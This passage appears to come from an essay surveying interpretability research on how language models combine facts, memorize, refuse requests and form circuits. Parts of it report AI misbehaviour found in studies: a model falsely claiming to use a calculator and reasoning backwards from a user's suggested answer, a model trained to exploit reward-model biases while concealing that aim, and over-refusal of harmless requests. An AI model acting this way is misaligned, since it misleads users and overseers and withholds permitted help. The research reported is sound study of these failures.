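The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it stopped answering with capitals.

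They also asked the model the same question about Oakland and found the corresponding California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from a direct link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have changed it.

The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much it normally contributes. A strong enough signal for California could outweigh a shortcut that usually matters a lot. Removing the Texas features without adding any others would measure the shortcut better. If "Austin" normally led the other state capitals by 10 logits, and its lead fell to 3 without the Texas features, the shortcut would supply about 3 of the 10, unless a backup mechanism had taken over.

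This evidence also comes from a single prompt and a few variations of it. The researchers chose the prompt because their method worked on it, and they say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested many more prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the model internally recall Stevie Wonder, and whether increasing this recall made the model rely more on what it knew about his mother. For certain types of question, they found evidence of both steps in over 80% of prompts. Averaged over all types, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models showed stronger evidence of the first step,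 but not of the second.

### Questions designed to have no shortcut

Another approach is to remove the shortcut from the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer in two steps, first recalling that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so a model could also guess the answer from her name alone. The United States is also a good guess for almost any question that asks for a country.

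They built a dataset that excludes such questions as far as possible:

1. They chose types of fact that are well known separately but that texts rarely combine, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in literature.
2. They removed questions where the name reveals the intermediate answer, as "University of Washington" reveals the country.
3. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose subject and answer occurred in the same document.
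4. For each model, they excluded questions that it could also answer without the subject, for example with "the person" in place of "Scarlett Johansson".
5. They excluded cases where the model wrote out the intermediate answer or listed several possible answers.

A model's score is the share of the remaining questions it answers correctly, counting only those where it knows both facts separately. The researchers tested 41 models. The two best had these scores:

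| Intermediate answer | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall score is very close to the score for years because years make up 96% of the dataset. If countries and years had counted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions, most of them about a university's country. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do much better.

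The two groups of questions differ in more than the intermediate answer. A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is, while a typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. Yang and colleagues speculate that during training, models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years.

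They also found an internal difference between the groups in Mistral 7B. They patched the model's activation at the end of a phrase like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt and checked whether the model then produced the intermediate answer. It did so more often for countries than for years. So when the model fails on a year question, the reason may often be that it failed to work out the year.

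The researchers also built a comparison dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but none of the precautions against shortcuts. Scores on it were about three times as high. Shortcuts probably explain much of this gap, though the comparison also counted lucky guesses.

A correct answer without a shortcut shows that a model can combine two facts, but not that it does so when a shortcut is available. The document search would almost certainly have excluded the Dallas question, since many texts mention both cities. The attribution graph and the filtered dataset therefore give evidence about different kinds of input.

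The training history of OLMo 7B, whose entire training data is public, gives some evidence about how the two-step route develops. At some point in training, the model knew both facts needed for 110 two-step questions that it was unlikely to answer by guessing, and it answered 13 of them correctly. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the separate facts first. The subject and answer never appeared together in any text it had trained on, so it couldn't have learned the association directly from one text.

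### Written steps that were computed, made up or worked backwards

GPT-4o scored 92.8% on the same dataset when it could write out its reasoning and 7.6% when it couldn't. Once a model has written "1984", the year is part of its input, and it only has to recall one more fact. Written steps can therefore replace part of the internal computation, but they don't necessarily show how the model arrived at each step.

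Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote similar-looking steps:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | The correct root | It computed the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | A value that it claimed to have got from a calculator | It guessed |
| The same cosine, with the user's own final answer to the problem | A value that leads to the user's answer | It worked backwards from the user's answer |

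The model had no calculator, so its claim in the second case was false. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers note that their method could have missed one. For instance, the model might have favoured certain digits because cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

In the third case, the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had said that the final answer was 4. In the graph, features for 4 and 5 lead to 4/5 = 0.8, which the model gave as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8.

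The researchers then changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's steps consistently led to whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct final answer. This test is convincing because it uses only the model's outputs and doesn't require an attribution graph.

The model handled the square-root and cosine problems differently, which is unsurprising because they differ in difficulty. The two cosine problems are a better example of different mechanisms within one task, because the model wrote a value for the same cosine by guessing in one and by dividing the user's answer in the other. This looks like switching between mechanisms, but the user's suggestion may always have some influence and decide the outcome only when the model can't do the calculation itself. The square-root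 problem supports this second explanation, because the model did some second-guessing there when the user suggested a wrong answer.

These results come from three prompts and variations on the suggested answer. The researchers chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model uses the suggestion, because their graphs don't trace what causes an attention head to attend to one word over another.

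### Removing weights that few texts depend on

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorized from general abilities across a whole model. Their method relies on curvature, which here measures how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights change in a particular direction. If a direction helps the model recite one memorized passage, a small change along it can ruin the recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high. But other texts don't use that direction, so its average curvature over many texts is low. With invented numbers for 1,000 texts:

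| Use of the direction | Curvature on the texts that use it | Texts that use it | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Reciting one passage | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove recitation and leave grammar intact. Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B, an open model, from about 20 million tokens of training text. They then split weight matrices in three of the model's 32 MLP layers into components. They kept the components with the highest average curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

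They first found evidence in image classifiers that this kind of edit can target memorization. In a classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, the edit cut the share of those images given their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. As in the small network that learned modular addition, removing the memorization revealed that the network had also learned the general rule.

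In the language model, the effects differed widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of the original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Surprisingly, the edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, including the correct products 80 and 160, but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. This is one example, and many of the edited model's other answers differed more from the original model's. But its score on a set of university-level mathematics questions also fell from 23.4% to 15.8%,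 while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed.

One explanation is that the model has memorized many sums. Another is that it computes them with precise directions that other tasks rarely use. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't show which is right.

Averaging curvature across texts makes this ambiguity hard to avoid. Suppose a model adds all numbers with a single mechanism, which has a curvature of 10 on texts that involve addition. If 10 of the 1,000 texts involve addition, the mechanism's average curvature is 0.1, the same as that of a mechanism for reciting one passage. The edit would delete both, although one stores a single passage and the other works for every sum.

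Averaging the curvature over a dataset of sums could distinguish a shared adder from a direction that stores the answer to one sum. The adder would have a high average because every example uses it, while the direction would have a low average.

The edit reduced accuracy on who leads a company by 78% relative to the original model, but changed accuracy on a country's largest city or a band's lead singer by only a few points. Accuracy generally fell most for relations whose subjects and answers rarely occur together in training data. This could mean that the model recalls common and rare facts by different mechanisms, but an edit that deletes rarely used directions would tend to damage rare facts even if the model recalled both the same way.

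The high scores for logical reasoning also need some caution. In an example that the researchers present as an improvement, the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as False, which the original model got wrong. But the edited model's written steps group the terms incorrectly and wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as True, so it reached the right answer by luck. The overall scores come from whole benchmarks, so they depend less on individual prompts than the attribution graphs do, but almost all the results for language tasks come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

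Curvature may also be better at describing a model as a whole than at identifying which examples it has memorized. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a related measure in image generators, based on changes to the input instead of the weights. The measure showed when a model had started to memorize its training data, but not how often the model copied a particular image.

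### Reliable parts that unreliable ones outweigh

Parallel mechanisms can also push towards different answers. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this in seven models that had to close brackets in a line of Python code. After "print(str(str(454", for example, the right continuation is three closing brackets. All the models represent one, two, three or four closing brackets as a single token, so the task is to choose the right one of four tokens. The models were nearly perfect with one or two brackets, but not with more:

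| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

The researchers converted the output of each attention head and many MLP neurons into logits for the four tokens. A component was right on a prompt if it gave the correct token the highest logit. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate for exactly one of the four bracket counts, and six were at least 70% accurate for exactly two. One head was almost 100% accurate for all four counts, better than the full model's average of 96%.

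A head that is accurate for only one number of brackets may not be counting. If it always promoted the token with four brackets, it would be right on every prompt that needs four and wrong on all others. A separate measurement supports this possibility, since most components also promoted tokens on prompts where those tokens were wrong.

On this account, the model makes an error when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Suppose the reliable heads add 3 to the logit for four brackets and the unreliable ones add 4 to the logit for three, so the model writes three. If we multiply the reliable heads' output by 1.5, they add 4.5 and the model writes four.

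Rai and colleagues tested this by ranking heads on one set of prompts, multiplying the outputs of the best heads by 1.1 to 2, and measuring accuracy on other prompts. Boosting 10 heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. Accuracy with one or two brackets stayed almost perfect even though the same heads were boosted on every prompt, so the heads weren't simply pushing the model towards longer answers. With up to 60 boosted heads, every model reached about 100% on every number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small with four.

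The heads also seem partly redundant. In Pythia, boosting either of two separate groups of four heads raised accuracy with four brackets to about 100%.

These experiments show that the models had the information they needed to answer correctly. They are weaker evidence that the unreliable components cause the errors, because the reliable signal might be too faint to produce the correct answer even without interference from those components. Ablating the unreliable components would test this directly.

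The prompts also limit how far the results apply. Each number of brackets has one template, and prompts from the same template differ only in a three-digit number. The 150 test prompts are therefore nearly identical, which may be why so many accuracies are near 0% or 100%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit of boosting.

In arithmetic, where the prompts varied more, boosting 30 heads helped much less consistently. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, but Llama-3-8B's accuracy on addition rose only from 82.3% to 84.3%, and GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong.

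### The same repeated text after different prompts

Mechanisms are easier to compare when their output is exactly the same. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, achieved this using a common fault of language models, getting stuck repeating a phrase. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The model ended up in a loop in 82% of cases. They then gave the model each repeated phrase twice, without the original sentence, and it continued the same loop.

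A trained map converted each attention head's output into next-token predictions. The output of one head in layer 8 favoured continuing the loop after ordinary text but counted against it after the copied phrase. The output of a head in layer 10 strongly favoured the loop only after the copied phrase.

Two other heads favoured it in both settings, but after ordinary text they became strongly active only once the phrase had occurred about twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one mechanism starts the loop after ordinary text, and the repeated phrase then activates a second mechanism that copies from the context. If so, the model adds a mechanism partway through a single output.

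The loops also responded differently when the researchers let the model choose less probable tokens. The model usually kept repeating the same words after several repetitions of a copied phrase, whereas after ordinary text it often still ended up in a loop, but with different words.

The model's confidence also differed between the two settings. After ordinary text, the model was confident in the repeated phrase from the start, but in the other setting it became confident only after about two repetitions. This difference is less informative because the researchers had selected the ordinary texts for leading to that phrase, while a single copy of the phrase gives the model little reason to repeat it.

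The results for this model come from thousands of prompts, so they don't depend on a few striking cases. But the study covers only three models from one family, and the differences were weaker in the smallest model. Mahaut and Franzon also read predictions from the heads without ablating them, so the heads may differ between the settings without causing the loops. Ablation could test for a double dissociation, in which removing the head in layer 8 breaks more of the loops that follow ordinary text and removing the head in layer 10 breaks more of those that follow a copied phrase.

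## Evidence from interventions: why a model refuses

A model may begin a reply with "I can't" for different reasons. The user may have asked for help stalking someone, for the birthplace of a basketball player who doesn't exist, or for an opinion on a soup that the model can't taste. The model must have used different information to arrive at each reply.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in activation space. This suggests a single mechanism for all refusals, although their work concerned harmful requests, and several mechanisms could act through the same direction. Later studies leave two main possibilities. The model may have a separate mechanism for each reason to refuse. Or different inputs may activate different detectors, one for each reason, which all feed a common final step that produces the refusal.

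Many experiments can't tell these apart:

| Experiment | Result if the mechanisms are separate | Result if the final step is common |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the detector for one reason | Only refusals for that reason weaken | Only refusals for that reason weaken |
| Damage late components used in one kind of refusal | Other kinds continue as before | Other kinds weaken too |
| Compare activations just before the reply | They differ between kinds of refusal | They are alike for all kinds |

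### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

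Harmless requests that a model refuses, and harmful ones that it answers, make it possible to separate harmfulness from refusal. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about a trading strategy. At the last token of the request, activations for refused harmless questions were on average closer to those for other harmless questions. At the end of the chat template, which follows the request, they were closer to those for harmful requests that the model refused, though in Llama 2 this was true only in the later layers. Harmful requests that the models answered showed the opposite pattern.

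The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. On harmless requests, adding either direction could make the models refuse. To test whether the directions also changed the model's judgement of harm, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

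This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but the two weren't tested in quite the same way. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input because it had little effect otherwise. Also, "No" is itself a sort of refusal, so the refusal direction might carry some information about harm that is outweighed by its push towards "No".

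The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal direction did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other categories (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. We would expect this if detectors for particular harms fed a common final step.

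The detectors may overlap, though. The direction for adult content controlled the model's yes-or-no judgement of hateful and violent requests as reliably as the direction for those requests did, but the direction for political campaigning controlled it in only 32% of cases.

### Eleven reasons to refuse

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The categories extend beyond harmful requests to include incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 it should answer.

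In the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for two categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, well below the 0.89 that Zhao and colleagues found for refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues compared only kinds of harm, which probably explains part of the gap. In Gemma, the directions for safety and content policy formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities or missing information formed another.

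Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when the researchers added them to the model's activations. They used 200 prompts, half of which the unsteered model refused. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals differed in style. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control for whether the model refuses, with the choice of direction mainly affecting how it refuses.

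I think this result is weaker evidence for a common final step than it looks. The researchers chose steering strengths that would produce a refusal rate of at least 90% on harmful prompts, so the similar rates partly result from that choice. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in Qwen-7B-Chat, which refused 50% of the harmful prompts with or without steering. Also, two separate mechanisms could both produce refusals if each were activated strongly enough.

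Removing a direction tests whether refusals depend on it. Without the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Refusals in these categories seem to depend partly on something they share with safety refusals and partly on something else.

Sparse autoencoders gave a similar result in Gemma and a Llama model. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while many others, such as those for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Joad and colleagues measured these features only at the token just before the reply. The shared core at that position is evidence for a common final step, but the other features show that the step isn't identical for every reason for refusing, though they may only select the wording.

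### From particular harms to refusal

If detectors feed into a common step, intervening on the detectors should also reveal this. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harm, the researchers selected the 20 features with the largest estimated effect on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. The researchers treated these as refusal features and the others as features for particular harms.

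Intervening on the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. The same intervention on much larger sets of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. So the harm features help activate the refusal features, as they must if refusals share a common final step.

The results varied between kinds of harm and between models. Features for particular harms had little effect on refusal by themselves in Llama. They had more effect in Gemma, where they may also influence the reply without acting through the shared features. The method also made shared features easier to find, because Yeo and colleagues considered only features that resembled the overall refusal direction. They ranked these features by their effect on the word "I", with which many refusals begin, so the search could have missed a mechanism that produced refusals in another form.

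Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for many particular kinds of harm feed into features for harmful requests in general. The particular features are active mainly in text like that used for pretraining, and the general ones mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. Later training therefore seems to have combined existing concepts into a new, broader one.

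### Dangerous requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared the two possibilities. They studied how Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your exact system prompt?" (A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation.) The directions for the two categories had a similarity of 0.25.

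They first tested whether each direction carries a style of refusing. They added the direction for one category to prompts from the other and counted certain words in the replies. "Safety words" include "harmful" and "illegal", and "AI words" include "language model". At the highest strength, the counts per 100 tokens were:

| Direction added | Prompts | Words counted | Without the direction | With the direction | With a random direction |
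|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Questions about the model | Safety words | 2.55 | 10.37 | 1.13–2.16 across all strengths |
| Questions about the model | Harmful requests | AI words | 0.21 | 2.75 | 0.22 |

With the harmful-content direction, the model still refused over 80% of the questions about itself, but it now explained that answering could harm people. The other direction produced a much smaller change. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-content direction represents both the category and the vocabulary of refusal, while the other mainly represents the category.

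The results with random directions make it unlikely that any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. But there were only ten prompts of each kind. The list of safety words also included stock phrases like "I cannot provide", so part of the increase may reflect a change in stock wording. The first baseline is misleading because a single reply accounts for much of it. The rise in the median from 1.02 to 11.32 is clearer evidence that the effect was general.

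The researchers also activated features associated with each direction while the model responded to 50 ordinary questions. The model refused eight questions when the harmful-content features were active and seven when the features for questions about itself were active. It refused none in 150 trials with random features. In one reply, the model called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

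At layer 20 of the model's 42 layers, refusals in each category depended mainly on the features for that category. This double dissociation is not enough to show separate mechanisms, because damage to two detectors that feed the same final step would also produce it. Khindkar and Povarova therefore repeated the test at layers 9 and 31. The harmful-content features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layers 20 and 31, whereas the features for questions about the model had a small effect at all three layers. Khindkar and Povarova take this difference as evidence for separate mechanisms.

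I don't find this convincing, because two detectors could operate at different depths and still feed into the same final step. The effect of the features for questions about the model was also too small to establish a profile. At layer 20, it was 0.20 on a five-point compliance scale (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55).

At layer 31, however, damaging the harmful-content features also weakened refusals of questions about the model, by 0.65 points, compared with 0.05 at layer 20. Such spillover in late layers would be expected if the two kinds of refusal shared a final step. The evidence is thin, since the confidence interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.05 to 1.35, and the study sampled only three layers.

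### Declining for lack of knowledge

To decline to give an invented player's birthplace, a model needs some sign that it can't recall the fact, rather than a sign that the request is harmful. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

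Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. The features that best separated the two were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on the film title "12 Angry Men" and another on the invented "20 Angry Men".

Adding the direction of the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every test question about unknown entities. The added vector was about twice the size of the residual stream, so this result alone is weak evidence of how the model normally works. But removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced these refusals, which suggests the model ordinarily uses it. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

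The unknown-entity feature also affected recall. Certain attention heads normally move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Adding the feature's direction made these heads attend less to the entity, even when the model could normally recall facts about it. The same feature can therefore both promote declining and interfere with finding an answer. The studies of harmful requests report no similar effect on recall. This difference is evidence for separate mechanisms, at least in the steps before the refusal.

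Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that features for familiar entities suppress them. An unfamiliar name leads to refusal because nothing suppresses this default, whereas a harmful request adds a signal that promotes refusal. Suppressing the default can also produce false answers. In one case, the model recognized a researcher's name, which apparently suppressed it, and then named the wrong paper.

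These features therefore seem to represent familiarity more than correct knowledge. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports another example. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently says the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, but steering with the entity features still affects this wrong answer.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 groups of four prompts matched in topic and wording. It finds some shared structure, but also features specific to each kind that emerge sharply in the final layers. If both kinds of refusal ended in exactly the same step, these differences should fade in those layers. However, the final layers also select words, so the features may only reflect the different wording of "I don't know" and "I can't help with that". Intervening on them could show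 whether they affect the decision to refuse or only its phrasing.

The models therefore probably use the same final step to refuse different kinds of harmful requests. When the reasons for refusing differ more, as harm and ignorance do, the refusals seem to share only part of the mechanism.

### Honesty and hidden aims

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various entities, and its output leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. The unknown-entity feature reduced this lean for known entities, and the known-entity feature slightly increased it for unknown ones. The features that influence whether the model declines to answer therefore also influence its answers about its own knowledge.

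A different feature may represent doubt about a particular answer. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, if one wrong answer and one right answer are compared, the feature is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, it is active on sentences about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause investigators haven't established. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test whether the feature affects the answer.

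Lindsey and colleagues studied a more deliberate form of dishonesty in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Training also penalized the model for mentioning this aim. One feature for the biases was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as conversations, but on only one when they were formatted as plain text. Five related features were active on 19% to 100% of the conversations and on at most 3% of the plain-text prompts.

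The model often followed a requested poem with a second poem about having written the first, a particular habit that training had never rewarded. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the second poem from about 48% to 12%, so the habit depended heavily on the general aim.

Training had directly rewarded another habit, adding chocolate to recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and stronger paths ran to it directly from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs. The two habits serve the same aim, but training seems to have given the chocolate habit an additional, more direct path.

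The general path still mattered for the soup, because suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The two paths therefore worked in parallel on that prompt, and the weaker one made enough difference to change the answer. The graph covers only one question, so the shortcut alone might be enough for other recipes.

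## Evidence from comparing circuits across subsets of one task

If a model handles every part of a task in the same way, a circuit found on one part should also work on the others. Researchers can test this without knowing what the circuit does, so they can compare many kinds of input at once. Rai and colleagues did this for addition, the indirect-object task, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes "Box D contains the". In sequence completion, it continues a repeating sequence of names.

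### One circuit for two tasks

They first checked whether the standard procedure would reveal a mixture of mechanisms when they had created the mixture themselves. They combined 300 addition prompts and 300 entity-binding prompts into one dataset, found a single circuit for it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared it with the circuits found on each task alone. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

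| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Its scores give no sign that it combines two mechanisms.

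Comparing the mixed circuit's connections with those of the two single-task circuits shows that it contains parts of both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit, yet it still scores 0.92 on addition. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore probably unnecessary, which helps explain how 5% of the model's connections can hold two mechanisms.

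Uneven mixtures of the two tasks also worked. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on the indirect-object task alone, and at 40% it matched that circuit's score.

When two tasks are mixed, the procedure can mostly leave out one mechanism instead of producing a merged circuit, as it did with connection b in the hundred-input example. When Rai and colleagues used plain edge attribution patching, a cruder way of estimating the scores, the circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

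### Versions of the same task

The researchers wrote 32 versions of the four tasks to look for diversity within a task. Some versions of the indirect-object task have three people instead of two, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". The entity-binding lists vary in length and in which box the question is about. Some addition problems have three numbers, and others are written in words. The researchers compared only versions that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across three models.

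To test transfer from version i to version j, they calculated

shortfall = f(circuit from j, tested on j) − f(circuit from i, tested on j)

where f is faithfulness. The transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts, which they estimated by resampling. For example, they asked Llama about the first or the last of eight boxes. The first-box circuit scored 0.52 on last-box questions, where the last-box circuit scored 0.91, a shortfall of 0.39. In the other direction the scores were 0.79 and 0.97, a shortfall of 0.18. The allowance for chance was 0.12, so the transfer failed both ways.

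| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. Small and large failures also count equally in these totals. Two pairs of addition circuits transferred in only one direction, but no addition circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. In effect, Llama's addition circuits worked on all the versions tested, at least for numbers the model represents as single tokens.

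Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions come from the indirect-object task. Three of those four are the change from names to letters, which failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit, and the letters circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. These failures are much milder than the −0.17 between tasks, so the two versions probably share a large part of their mechanism. The weakest of the seven pairs barely counts as failing in both directions, because its shortfall in one direction was 0.059, just above the allowance of 0.053.

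The other three pairs all involve the last box in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for the first and last boxes were the least similar. We might expect them to be similar, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that models rely mainly on position at both ends of a list and on several mechanisms in the middle. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth. This suggests that the parts the model uses change gradually along the list, without a sharp switch between mechanisms.

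### Why transfer in one direction is ambiguous

Most of the pairs transferred in only one direction. Suppose a circuit found on easy inputs fails on hard ones, but a circuit found on hard inputs works on both. At least two arrangements could produce this result:

| Arrangement | Parts the model uses on easy inputs | Parts it uses on hard inputs | Circuit found on easy inputs | Circuit found on hard inputs |
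|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs need an extra step | a | a and b | a | a and b |
| The model switches mechanisms | a | b | a | a and b |

In the second row, the circuit for hard inputs includes *a* even though the model doesn't need it there. This could easily happen when a circuit has room for many unnecessary connections, especially if *a* is slightly active on hard inputs. Ablating *a* in the full model on hard inputs would distinguish the two cases, because the answers should change only in the first.

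Another possibility is that the search worked better on one dataset than on the other. In Qwen, the first-box circuit scored 0.80 on first-box questions, and the last-box circuit scored 1.22 on the same questions. The first-box circuit scored only 0.27 on last-box questions, but this may be weaker evidence of a different mechanism than it looks, because the circuit wasn't especially good on first-box questions either.

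When transfer fails in both directions, each circuit lacks something needed to process the other subset's inputs. This is stronger evidence for different mechanisms than failure in one direction, though different components could still carry out the same algorithm.

### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to sort the examples before averaging their scores. It works as follows:

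1. Compute an attribution score for every connection on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each example's marks into 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering method to group examples with similar numbers.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

In the hundred-input example, this should put the 80 inputs that need a in one group and the 20 that need b in another. The search would then return a and s for the first group, and b and s for the second.

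In all three models, every group the method produced contained examples from only one task, although the method had no access to the task labels. Dividing a dataset at random also produces circuits that differ somewhat, so the researchers repeated the procedure with random groups of the same sizes. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, while circuits from the method's groups generally worked on one task and failed on the other.

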